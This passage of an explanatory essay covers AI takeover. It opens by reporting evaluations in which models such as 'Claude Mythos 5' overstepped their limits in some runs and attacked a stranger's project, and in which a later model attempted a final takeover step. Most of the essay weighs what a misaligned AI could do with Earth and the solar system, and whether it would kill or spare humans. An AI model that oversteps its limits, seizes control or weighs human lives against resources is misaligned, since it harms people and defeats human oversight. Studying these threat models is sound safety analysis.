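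The models' written reasoning helped the institute distinguish a model that stopped out of principle from one that stopped because of an obstacle, which their actions alone would not have shown. If today's models were commonly waiting for a chance to seize power, their reasoning would probably contain traces of this. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not faithfully reflect why a model acts, and the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

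Serious incidents also look rare. After finding the fourth of its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged and found no other case as severe. But most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to misbehave, so four in 481 million isn't the rate at which models misbehave when they have one. In the institute's test, where Mythos 5 did have an opportunity, it overstepped in about one run in five.

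Trained dispositions are probably good evidence of how the next model will behave in situations much like the tests. They become weaker evidence as the stakes and the AI's freedom of action grow, and control of the world would be the largest such change possible. The first AI to have that control would also be one that nobody has tested yet. It would come from later rounds of training, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, and a developer's next model won't necessarily behave as well as its earlier ones. For example, GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step in the institute's scenarios, but GPT-6 Astra, two models later, attempted it in nearly a third of them.

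## What could it do with the Earth and the solar system?

An AI in control of the Earth could pursue its goals only as fast as it could build and run machines. Software can change in an afternoon, but mines, power stations and rockets take time to build, and running them gives off heat. These constraints apply whatever the AI's goals are, so people can estimate them with more confidence than the goals themselves.

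Controlling a planet means deciding where its energy goes, what its factories make, which messages get through, how each piece of land is used, and what happens to the climate. No government controls all of these today. Unlike a government, an AI that ran the machines directly wouldn't need people to obey its orders, but each system would still depend on the others. Factories need electricity, power stations need spare parts, and both need land and communications. An AI that controlled only the communications networks could disrupt the other systems but couldn't build anything. Nobody operates the climate, which responds to what happens in the other systems, so an AI that wanted to keep it steady would have to limit those systems or build something to offset their effects.

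### Factories that build factories

World output takes decades to double partly because new factories need workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. If AI-run robots could do all physical work, robots and factories could build more of both, and each addition would let them build faster. Researchers call the result an industrial explosion.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables to estimate how fast industry could grow. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can reproduce itself. With robots in place of workers and almost all output going into expansion, this method gives a doubling time of about a year. Allowing for construction time, doubling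 would still take well under two years. It would take closer to two years than one without fossil fuels, and 20 months if people consumed half the output.

The calculation uses 2017 production methods and assumes no new science, but it does assume AI that doesn't exist yet, which could do any human job, including operating machinery. Given such AI, the robots look affordable. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

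The first few years would be much slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and factories may hire more people for a while.

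Some of the obvious bottlenecks are weaker than they look. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but solar and nuclear power could replace it. Binder thinks regulation would delay the process without stopping it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. That argument depends on rivalry between countries, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that already controlled all of them and could grow the economy as slowly as it liked.

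The estimate is better evidence about what is possible than about what would happen. The tables show the proportions in which industries buy from one another now, and nobody has tested whether those proportions would hold if every industry were a hundred times bigger. Binder expects new technology to push growth above his figure long before industry reaches that size.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss much faster growth. They divide an industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They consider the case for output doubling every week and the natural resources that might limit it. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so very fast copying is physically possible. But a bacterium doesn't have to make computer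 chips, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. Doubling times of one to two years have much better support than weekly doubling.

### The energy budget

Energy use is a convenient measure of how far such growth could go, because every machine needs energy and physics limits the supply. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that much sunlight, and the Sun emits about three billion times as much as the Earth absorbs. Repeated doubling would cover even these ratios quickly.

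| Level | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at one-year doublings | Years at five-year doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10^13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 13 | 13 | 65 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 44 | 220 |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, which doubles it every 35 years. At that pace, the 13 doublings would take about 450 years. If energy use doubled every year, they would take 13 years.

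The later rows are arithmetic, not a forecast. Energy use might grow more slowly than output, and the last 31 doublings would have to happen in space. With weekly doublings, energy use would match the Sun's total power in ten months, but a spacecraft can take that long to reach another planet.

If the energy came from solar farms, land would become scarce well before the third row. If they produced 20 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, supplying today's energy use would take about a million square kilometres. After energy use had doubled six times, it would take 64 million, more than two-fifths of all the land on Earth, counting farms and forests. Nuclear power would need far less land, but it has a different limit.

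### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much warmer. The radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so:

warming = T × [(1 + h)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero, and h is the waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Today h is less than 0.0002, and the warming it causes is negligible compared with the warming from greenhouse gases. The table applies the formula to later doublings and compares the results with the danger levels that Balbi and Lingam take from other research.

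| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | What warming of about this size might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8°C | Add to existing climate change |
| 8 | 4% | 3°C | Severely disrupt the climate |
| 9 | 9% | 6°C | Cause a global collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C | Make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals |
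| 12 | 69% | 40°C | Begin the loss of the oceans |

After six doublings, waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Three doublings later, which would take only three years at one doubling a year, much of the living world might be collapsing. The oceans would delay some of the warming, but feedbacks that the formula leaves out, such as extra water vapour, would add to it.

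If machines became efficient enough to do the same work with a tenth of the heat, growth could continue for only 3.3 more doublings before causing the same warming. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear plants, because most of the light they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. With perfect panels, this heat would be about 30% of the power they supply, which would allow less than two more doublings. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat directly, but there may not be enough of either.

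Waste heat therefore limits industry on the Earth's surface to about six to nine doublings, if whoever is in charge wants the planet to stay habitable. With Binder's slow start and a doubling every one to two years after that, a fully automated economy would complete the first six doublings in roughly 10 to 14 years. An AI could then stop expanding its industry, move it into space, shade the planet, or let the planet heat up.

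### Would machines need a cool Earth?

James Lovelock thought that superintelligent machines would keep the planet cool for their own sake. He originated the Gaia theory, which treats the Earth as a system in which living things help keep conditions suitable for life. In his 2019 book *Novacene* he called the machines "cyborgs" and expected them to think thousands of times faster than people. But he believed they would live in peace with humans. They would need "us and the whole organic world" to regulate the climate, he wrote in a passage adapted for Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020).

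His reason was that heat threatens machines as well as animals. Lovelock, in *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C. Above that, water vapour would trap more heat, which would evaporate more water, until the Earth became as hot and dead as Venus. On the way there, the atmosphere at the surface might turn into a kind of steam that dissolves rock, which even silicon-based intelligence could not survive. Living things hold off this heating by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Tiny sea creatures have locked up huge amounts of it in chalk.

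The argument is partly convincing. An AI that depended on data centres and factories on Earth would have good reason not to wreck the climate, and it might be wary of damaging ecosystems that it didn't fully understand. It would probably judge the danger better than people have.

But 47°C is a very loose limit. The Earth now averages about 15°C, so machines that cared only about Lovelock's limit could accept 32°C of warming. By the formula above, waste heat would cause that much warming after 11 to 12 doublings of energy use. Biodiversity might collapse after nine, when energy use was about a sixth as high. Machines would have a reason to stop earlier only if they relied on living things to do the cooling.

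The machines might not rely on the organic world for long. A sunshade in space could cancel waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight by blocking about 1% of the light heading for the Earth. It would need to cover roughly 1.3 million square kilometres, about the size of Peru. No one could build that today, but it would be a small project for an industry that could take planets apart. Lovelock wrote that machines would need the organic world "initially at least". He also conceded in an interview with Discover that they might not worry about the Sun's slow warming, because it would seem unbelievably far away to such fast thinkers.

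An AI that needed living things would not necessarily need people. Plankton and plants do most of the climate regulation. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, and the machines would already have intelligence. His argument gives an early AI a motive to protect forests and oceans, which might benefit humans, but it gives a later AI with most of its industry in space much less reason to protect them.

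### Taking Mercury apart

Industry in space could grow without heating the Earth. The Sun is the largest nearby source of energy, and almost all of its light misses the planets. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. The most practical version is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and panels, each in its own orbit.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that automated machines could build one from the planet Mercury in about 31 years. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough for material to escape its gravity fairly easily. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to launch material into orbit. Other machines would turn the material into collectors, which would beam power back for more launches. The calculation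 rests on five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them.
- The first power source is that single square kilometre of panels.
- A tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material.
- Making the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury is suitable material.

The process is fast because each collector can power the lifting of enough material to build many more. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about nine billion watts, of which 300 million would go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine million joules, so the collector could lift about a billion kilograms a year. Half of that would be usable, enough for about 130 more square kilometres of collector. Even with a five-year wait before each batch starts work, growth at this rate would surround the Sun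 within a few decades, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years. If each collector could lift only a tenth as much, the job would take about 60% longer.

The 31 years begin only once such machines exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will learn to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task a person can do. They thought this plausible within a few thousand years. A superintelligence might do this much sooner, but their calculation doesn't show that it would.

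The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the plan has a waste-heat problem. Near the end, much of the Sun's output would be going to one small planet. If all of it became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 degrees to radiate it away. Launch equipment and the ground itself would melt at far lower temperatures. If the lifting produces as much heat as useful work, keeping the surface at 2,000 degrees above absolute zero, about where rock and iron melt, would stretch the job to roughly 850 years. At 4,000 degrees, near the highest melting point of any known material, it would take about 53 years.

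This objection is serious for the 31-year figure but weaker for the swarm itself. The original design averages half a millimetre of iron, but the reflecting film could be several hundred times thinner. If the swarm needed only 1% of Mercury's mass, lifting it would take less than 2% of the energy, cutting the 850 years to about 14. Machines could also mine asteroids, which have weaker gravity and are spread out enough to cool easily, though the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

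A swarm's effect on the Earth depends on its distance from the Sun. A complete one at Mercury's distance would block the sunlight that plants need, unless its builder left a gap. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) studied spheres made of solar cells, which work poorly when hot. Life on Earth could survive inside a complete sphere only if the sphere lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would get warmer. A partial sphere a little more than twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is could collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C, but it would need more silicon than Mercury's rock contains. Still, an AI that stopped at 4% would give up only the last few steps of its growth, since collecting all of the Sun's power would take fewer than five more doublings.

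### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed a swarm to launch probes, each carrying a small machine that could build copies of itself on arrival. A single launch site could send probes directly to every galaxy within reach, without hopping from star to star, because travelling further through almost empty space mainly means waiting longer. The remaining galaxies are permanently out of range because the universe is expanding.

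| Rocket used to slow down | Speed compared with light | Galaxies in range | Sun's output needed with 30-gram machines | With 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The results depend heavily on how small a self-copying machine can be. Thirty grams is a guess based on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies their weakest assumptions. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust hits like a grenade, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy to make sure one arrives. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, they would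 need about 700 trillion by their formula.

If expansion is this easy, some other civilisation should probably have done it already, which is a reason to doubt the calculation. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from more than two million galaxies, yet astronomers see no sign of any. Perhaps nobody else is out there, or visitors are hiding. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that some unknown limit might make such machines impossible. Genewein and colleagues don't take it for granted that a superintelligence could build a Dyson sphere.

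### What intelligence can't overcome

Even a superintelligent AI couldn't send a message faster than light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. To a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, as Lovelock imagined, that would seem like nearly two months. An AI spread across the solar system couldn't consult all its parts before every decision, so the distant ones would have to act on their own, and it would need to trust them to keep the same goals. If it sent probes to other galaxies, it could never correct a mistake in time.

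Thermodynamics limits computing as well as industry. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum set by Landauer's principle. Computers that gave off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs could therefore erase at most about 4 × 10^35 bits a second at that temperature. That limit is very high, but greater intelligence wouldn't let an AI exceed it. The minimum falls with temperature, so an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might prefer somewhere much colder than the Earth.

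In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, an AI that measured the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would gain about ten doublings, so it could forecast about 20 days further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. An AI that can act needs prediction less than one that can only watch, just as a thermostat can keep a house warm without predicting the weather. But an AI that made a large, irreversible change to the climate or to an ecosystem couldn't be sure what would follow.

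It would also have to do experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that some systems, including living organisms, economies and societies, may be too complex to simulate precisely enough, so experiments on them have to run at the system's own pace. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that running many experiments at once helps only up to a point, because the result of one often determines which should come next. If a side effect of a drug takes ten years to appear, a million AI researchers can test a million drugs at once, but they still have to wait ten years for the results, and another ten if the next drug depends on what they learn.

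Having to run experiments would slow the discovery of new technology more than the spread of technology that already works. Binder's factories need no new science, so they could multiply while the AI waited for experimental results. A self-copying machine on Mercury would need a lot of testing first, and each failure there might delay the project by months or years.

Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game, as a perfect chess player would if it started with only a king against a full set of pieces. An AI with no factories or power stations of its own may be at a similar disadvantage. Once it had them, humans might be the ones at a disadvantage.

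## Would it keep humans alive?

An AI with its own factories and power stations wouldn't need people to run them, but about eight billion people would still be living on the land around them. The best-known argument that these people would die comes from Soares, who imagines an AI completely indifferent to humans and other animals. He argues that it would kill them as a side effect of using the things they live on.

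Such an AI could burn plants and animals for fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. The rest of the solar system has far more energy and material, but the AI could mine the asteroids and still burn the forests, as long as the forests yielded more energy than it used to harvest them.

Burning living things would gain the AI very little, though. Soares estimates, from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre would release about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day, so it would save the AI about ten days of collecting sunlight. Waste heat is more likely to kill people. An AI that let its industry grow as fast as possible could make the Earth too hot for them without deciding to harvest anything. Christiano finds this easier to believe than the Earth freezing because a Dyson swarm blocks its sunlight.

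Soares also gives a reason the AI might kill people deliberately. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Killing everyone might be easier than protecting all the AI's machinery against whatever they built next. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that the AI would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every person. If it used 1,000 watts to watch each person, ten times what a human body runs on, the total would be 8 trillion watts. That is about 40% of the energy humanity uses now, but only one part in nearly 50 trillion of the Sun's output. It might be a heavy demand on an AI that had just taken over, but it would be negligible for one with a Dyson swarm. This motive for killing is therefore strongest early on, when people could also do the AI the most harm.

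### Would it leave the Earth its sunlight?

People who aren't worried often say that space is vast, so a superintelligence could take what it wants elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He agrees that sparing the Earth would be cheap. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a tiny disc, and the share of sunlight that reaches it is:

share = (radius of the Earth / (2 × distance from the Sun))² = (6,400 km / 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

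An AI that left a gap in its swarm for the Earth would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, and the AI would likewise need a motive to give up even a tiny share of its energy. If Arnault did give $77 to causes at random, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that.

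Readers objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one count, and that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. They also argued that a billionaire who refuses a stranger $77 might still spend it to save a harmless alien species from extinction. These are fair points about Arnault, but each assumes he has a motive, such as generosity or respect for property, and the dispute is about whether an AI would have one. Another reader imagined a future AI replying that all its AI predecessors would want an Earth too. Giving a billion AIs as much sunlight as Earth receives would use 45% of the Sun's output.

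### Could people pay their way?

Trade might give an AI a reason to keep people alive. Economists have known the principle of comparative advantage for two centuries: two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to make. Suppose people and an AI both want batteries and cables.

| | Batteries per hour | Cables per hour |
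|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 4 |
| One of the AI's machines | 100 | 100 |

Making a battery takes a person as long as making four cables, but it takes the AI's machines only as long as making one cable. If they trade two cables for a battery, both are better off. The person spends an hour making four cables, swaps two for a battery and keeps the other two. Without trade, the hour would have produced only the battery. The AI gives away a battery that took as much machine time as one cable, and gets two cables for it.

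Suppose this person works ten hours a day, and the land and energy that support them could instead run another machine for just as long.

| What the AI does | Its gain per day, in cables |
|---|---|
| Ignores the person | 0 |
| Buys all the person's cables at two per battery | 20 |
| Buys them on the best terms the person would accept | Just under 30 |
| Takes the land and energy | 1,000 |

The AI still gains from trading with the person, but it would gain more than 30 times as much by taking the land. If it would lose only the trade by failing, the attempt would be worth making with any chance of success above 3%. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has an example in which a chance of one in 50,000 is enough. The paper concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some other protection, but doesn't protect people by itself.

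*why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to the original theory's assumption that each side can choose to be left alone. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to produce a unit of cloth and a unit of wine, and Portugal needs 170. If England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine, and they trade, they can have the same goods for 200 and 160 hours, so both are better off than if they were left alone. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still want the Portuguese to make wine, because that remains the efficient arrangement, but the dictator would decide whether they got anything for it.

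Even an AI that respected property might not pay people enough to live on. *on comparative advantage and agi* points out that comparative advantage only determines who should do which task. In its example, a person could sell 40 cables after ten hours' work. If AIs bid up the price of land until a day's food cost 50 cables, that person would starve even while making trades that benefited both sides. Something similar happened to horses, whose population in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since recovered to more than 6 million, largely because people enjoy riding.

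The economics writer Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage would keep people in work. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he concedes that this argument could fail if AIs and people competed for a scarce resource such as energy.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that misalignment and a vast difference in strength aren't enough to guarantee catastrophe. It starts with people who can punish an AI, then removes that power, then any rivals that also want what people produce, and in the bleakest case the AI's long-term stake in humanity's future. Such a stake could give an AI a strong reason to leave people enough to keep working. If seizing everything would bring it 100 units once, and leaving people enough to keep working would bring it 10 units every year, a patient AI would gain more by leaving them enough. But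 if machines on the same land could produce more than 10 units a year, the AI would do better without people.

### Strong and weak species that get along

Stronger species often leave weaker ones alone. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys and ignore their young, which would be easy prey, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Divers usually avoid jellyfish. Some writers conclude that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. They argue that greater ability would make it easier for the AI to work around people as well as to exterminate them.

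The examples show that inequality alone doesn't lead to extermination, but they cover only today's relationships, so they leave out the species that people have already wiped out. Bees are useful because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate most crops, and people mostly ignore jellyfish because they don't want to build where jellyfish live. Human indifference has been much worse for rainforest animals, because people wanted their land.

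The Victorian writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when this could happen. If AI systems sometimes fail on a large scale, and people mainly restore the ones that behave well, good behaviour helps an AI survive. Suppose a solar storm shuts down every AI, and people restart 90% of the well-behaved ones and 10% of the others. Good behaviour then makes an AI nine times as likely to come back. But if nine in ten AIs of either kind could restart themselves, and people restarted the rest in the same proportions, good behaviour would give little advantage, because 99% of the well-behaved AIs and 91% of the others would return.

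The paper also warns that people could die out even if AIs remained fairly well behaved. The level of good behaviour at which AIs multiply fastest might be too low to sustain the human population. The AI population would then shrink too if it depended on people to replenish it, but would keep growing if it could replenish itself.

### Greenblatt's estimate

An AI's self-interest therefore protects people only while they are useful or dangerous to it. After that, their survival depends on whether the AI has some other motive to spare them. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about 50% of people would die on average.

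He doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain their power through deals with people and mostly keep those deals. "Death" includes changes made to people without their informed consent that they would consider as bad as death, such as altering their brains so that they approve of the AI. It also includes copying someone's mind into a computer against their will, unless they would accept this on reflection. "Extinction" means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

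Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all, probably through industrial growth. But he thinks even a very weak motivation to spare them would be enough to prevent that. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of them. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Sheltering people while industry ruined the planet would take less, and running digital copies of them might take about a trillionth.

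He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least this much motivation, and gives a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it wouldn't accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might just neglect to do it, as human organisations often neglect easy tasks that nobody there cares much about. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

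Two adjustments make this slightly more hopeful. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares enough to devote more than a thousandth of its effort to keeping people alive, which would overcome most of these obstacles. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. A slight motivation to keep people alive wouldn't do much to prevent the other two causes of death in the table.

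| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants people dead, or wants to change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%, and treating them as independent gives 22%, so 25% is a slightly pessimistic rounding. Greenblatt then assumes that about 35% of people would die in the remaining 75% of cases, which adds roughly 25% and brings the average share of people killed to 50%.

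Deaths during the takeover are especially hard to estimate. A weak AI might have to kill many people to win, or to stop them from taking power back, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. A strong AI could gain control with little violence, and might want to avoid killing people while it still needed human allies. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Coups may be a poor guide, though, because a general who seizes power still wants a population to govern and an AI might not.

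### Where would a small motive come from?

An AI could pick up some concern for people from its training, because companies train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful and considerate. Christiano argues that it would be strange to expect none of this to survive. Evolution wasn't directed at making people kind to cows or strangers, yet most people care a little about both. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100, and humanity spends far more than that on causes that bring it no practical benefit. An AI would have to devote a smaller share of its resources to such causes than humanity does to ignore people completely.

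However, humans are only one example of an intelligent species, and perhaps an unusual one. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, and that those details would differ in a very different mind. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a resource for their book, he and Yudkowsky suppose for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It could still act on that preference in terrible ways. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them. An AI that liked humans might also want to improve them, as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could.

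Greenblatt's other possible motive for keeping humans alive is trade with someone more powerful than present-day humans. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who cared about humanity and would offer something in return for human survival. One reader of Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might also want a good reputation, since aliens would be wary of dealing with an AI that had killed its makers. Others doubted that aliens would see killing such weak creatures as breaking an agreement.

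A stranger possibility is what philosophers call acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate without contact because each can predict what the other would do. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain other civilisations that built AIs and kept control of them. Such a civilisation might decide to give some resources to the goals of AIs that spare their makers. An AI on Earth that predicted this could spare people so that its own goals would receive some of those resources. Both sides would have to reason this way and predict each other well, which nobody has shown to be possible in practice. Yet Greenblatt, discussing his estimate, said that perhaps 60% of his confidence in small motives came from some kind of trade and 40% from the AI caring about people for their own sake.

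One reader who accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning still put the chance that the AI would care even a little about keeping humans alive at no more than 10–15%. The reader attributed about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans elsewhere who had kept control of their AI, and 5–10% to aliens. The next table keeps Greenblatt's 20% chance of failure and changes only the chance that the AI has a small motive to keep humans alive.

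| Chance of a small motive | Chance that it exists and is enough |
|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 68% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 12% (the reader) | 10% |

If the reader's figure is right, industrial growth would probably kill nearly everyone in most takeovers. The estimate therefore depends mainly on an input nobody can measure.

Another objection is that even a tiny fraction of an AI's resources can be a lot in absolute terms. An AI that could reach the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's most ambitious case would give up about four of them if sparing the Earth took a billionth of its resources. An AI that liked having humans around, but liked a galaxy full of computers more, would not spare them. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to make the sacrifice, and that most people wouldn't kill a planet of aliens to gain a galaxy. This answers the charge that his reasoning was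 mistaken, but it also makes 85% harder to believe, because the AI has to be willing to give up four galaxies for humans, not just prefer a world with them in it when all else is equal.

If a one-in-a-billion preference can lead an AI to save humanity, another just as slight could lead it to turn the Earth into a monument or a nature reserve without people. Greenblatt thinks the AI could usually satisfy such wishes and still keep people alive elsewhere. That seems plausible for an AI that considers all its preferences carefully, but today's models don't always do so. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project even though it could say that doing so would cause real harm.

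### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone?

An average of 50% deaths could mean that half of humanity dies, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does. Levin, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks outcomes near the extremes are much more likely than outcomes in between. The table shows Levin's overall forecast, which also covers futures with no AI takeover.

| Outcome | Probability |
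|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept somewhat like zoo animals | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills less than 1% | 63% |

Levin's main argument is that people would fight back rather than wait for the oceans to boil. Either the resistance would succeed early, or the AI would have a reason to kill the resisters. The things that keep people alive also tend to fail together. Hospitals hold down deaths in an epidemic until they fill up, and an army can protect civilians until it loses, after which deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half the passengers.

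The comparison is limited because everyone on an airliner goes through the same crash, while people on Earth live in very different places and depend on power grids to very different degrees. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europeans but stopped well short of killing everyone. Unlike a plague, an AI that expected survivors to threaten it would have reason to go on killing, so Levin's argument is stronger for a contested takeover than for accidental deaths.

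Levin also puts average deaths given a takeover at about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Part of this gap may come from how each defines a takeover. Levin seems to assume every takeover kills more than 1% of people, because the top two rows alone produce the 89% figure. If the middle row is counted as half of humanity, those rows give average deaths of 33 out of 37. Greenblatt allows for takeovers that kill almost nobody, and including more of these would lower Levin's figure.

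Christiano's guesses from 2023 are closer to Greenblatt's. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that one would kill most people, mainly within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to replace human labour. He said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Greenblatt and Levin both think the difference between their estimates shouldn't much change what people do now, since a takeover would be disastrous under either.

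### Alive, but not in charge

None of these estimates measures how good the survivors' lives would be or how much they could decide for themselves. An AI that cared slightly about keeping people alive might satisfy that preference by putting them in shelters while its industry destroyed everything outside. Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining even a happy humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled much of the universe with worthwhile lives. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried that talk of AIs caring slightly distracts from outcomes worse than death, in which an AI keeps people alive but treats them horribly.

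Humanity could also slowly die out while everyone alive was comfortable. In an episode of the TV series *Stargate SG-1*, aliens make people healthier and better off while secretly sterilising them. A milder version, in which couples had one child on average, would take much longer. Each generation would be half the size of the last, so eight billion people would fall to about eight million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, and to fewer than a million after thirteen. This wouldn't count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition, because millions of people would still be alive at the end of his 300-year period.

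Other readers of Yudkowsky debated whether people could live well as something like an AI's pets. One thought that being a happy pet was clearly better than being dead, and that many people today live good lives without supporting themselves. Another replied that individuals might have great freedom in their own lives, but that human choices would no longer affect the course of civilisation. Legal rights might not help much. If dogs could own property, it is hard to see how to stop people from cheating them out of it, and a superintelligence might cheat people just as easily. A reader suggested a guaranteed income, so that people who lost everything could start again, but the AI would have to keep paying it.

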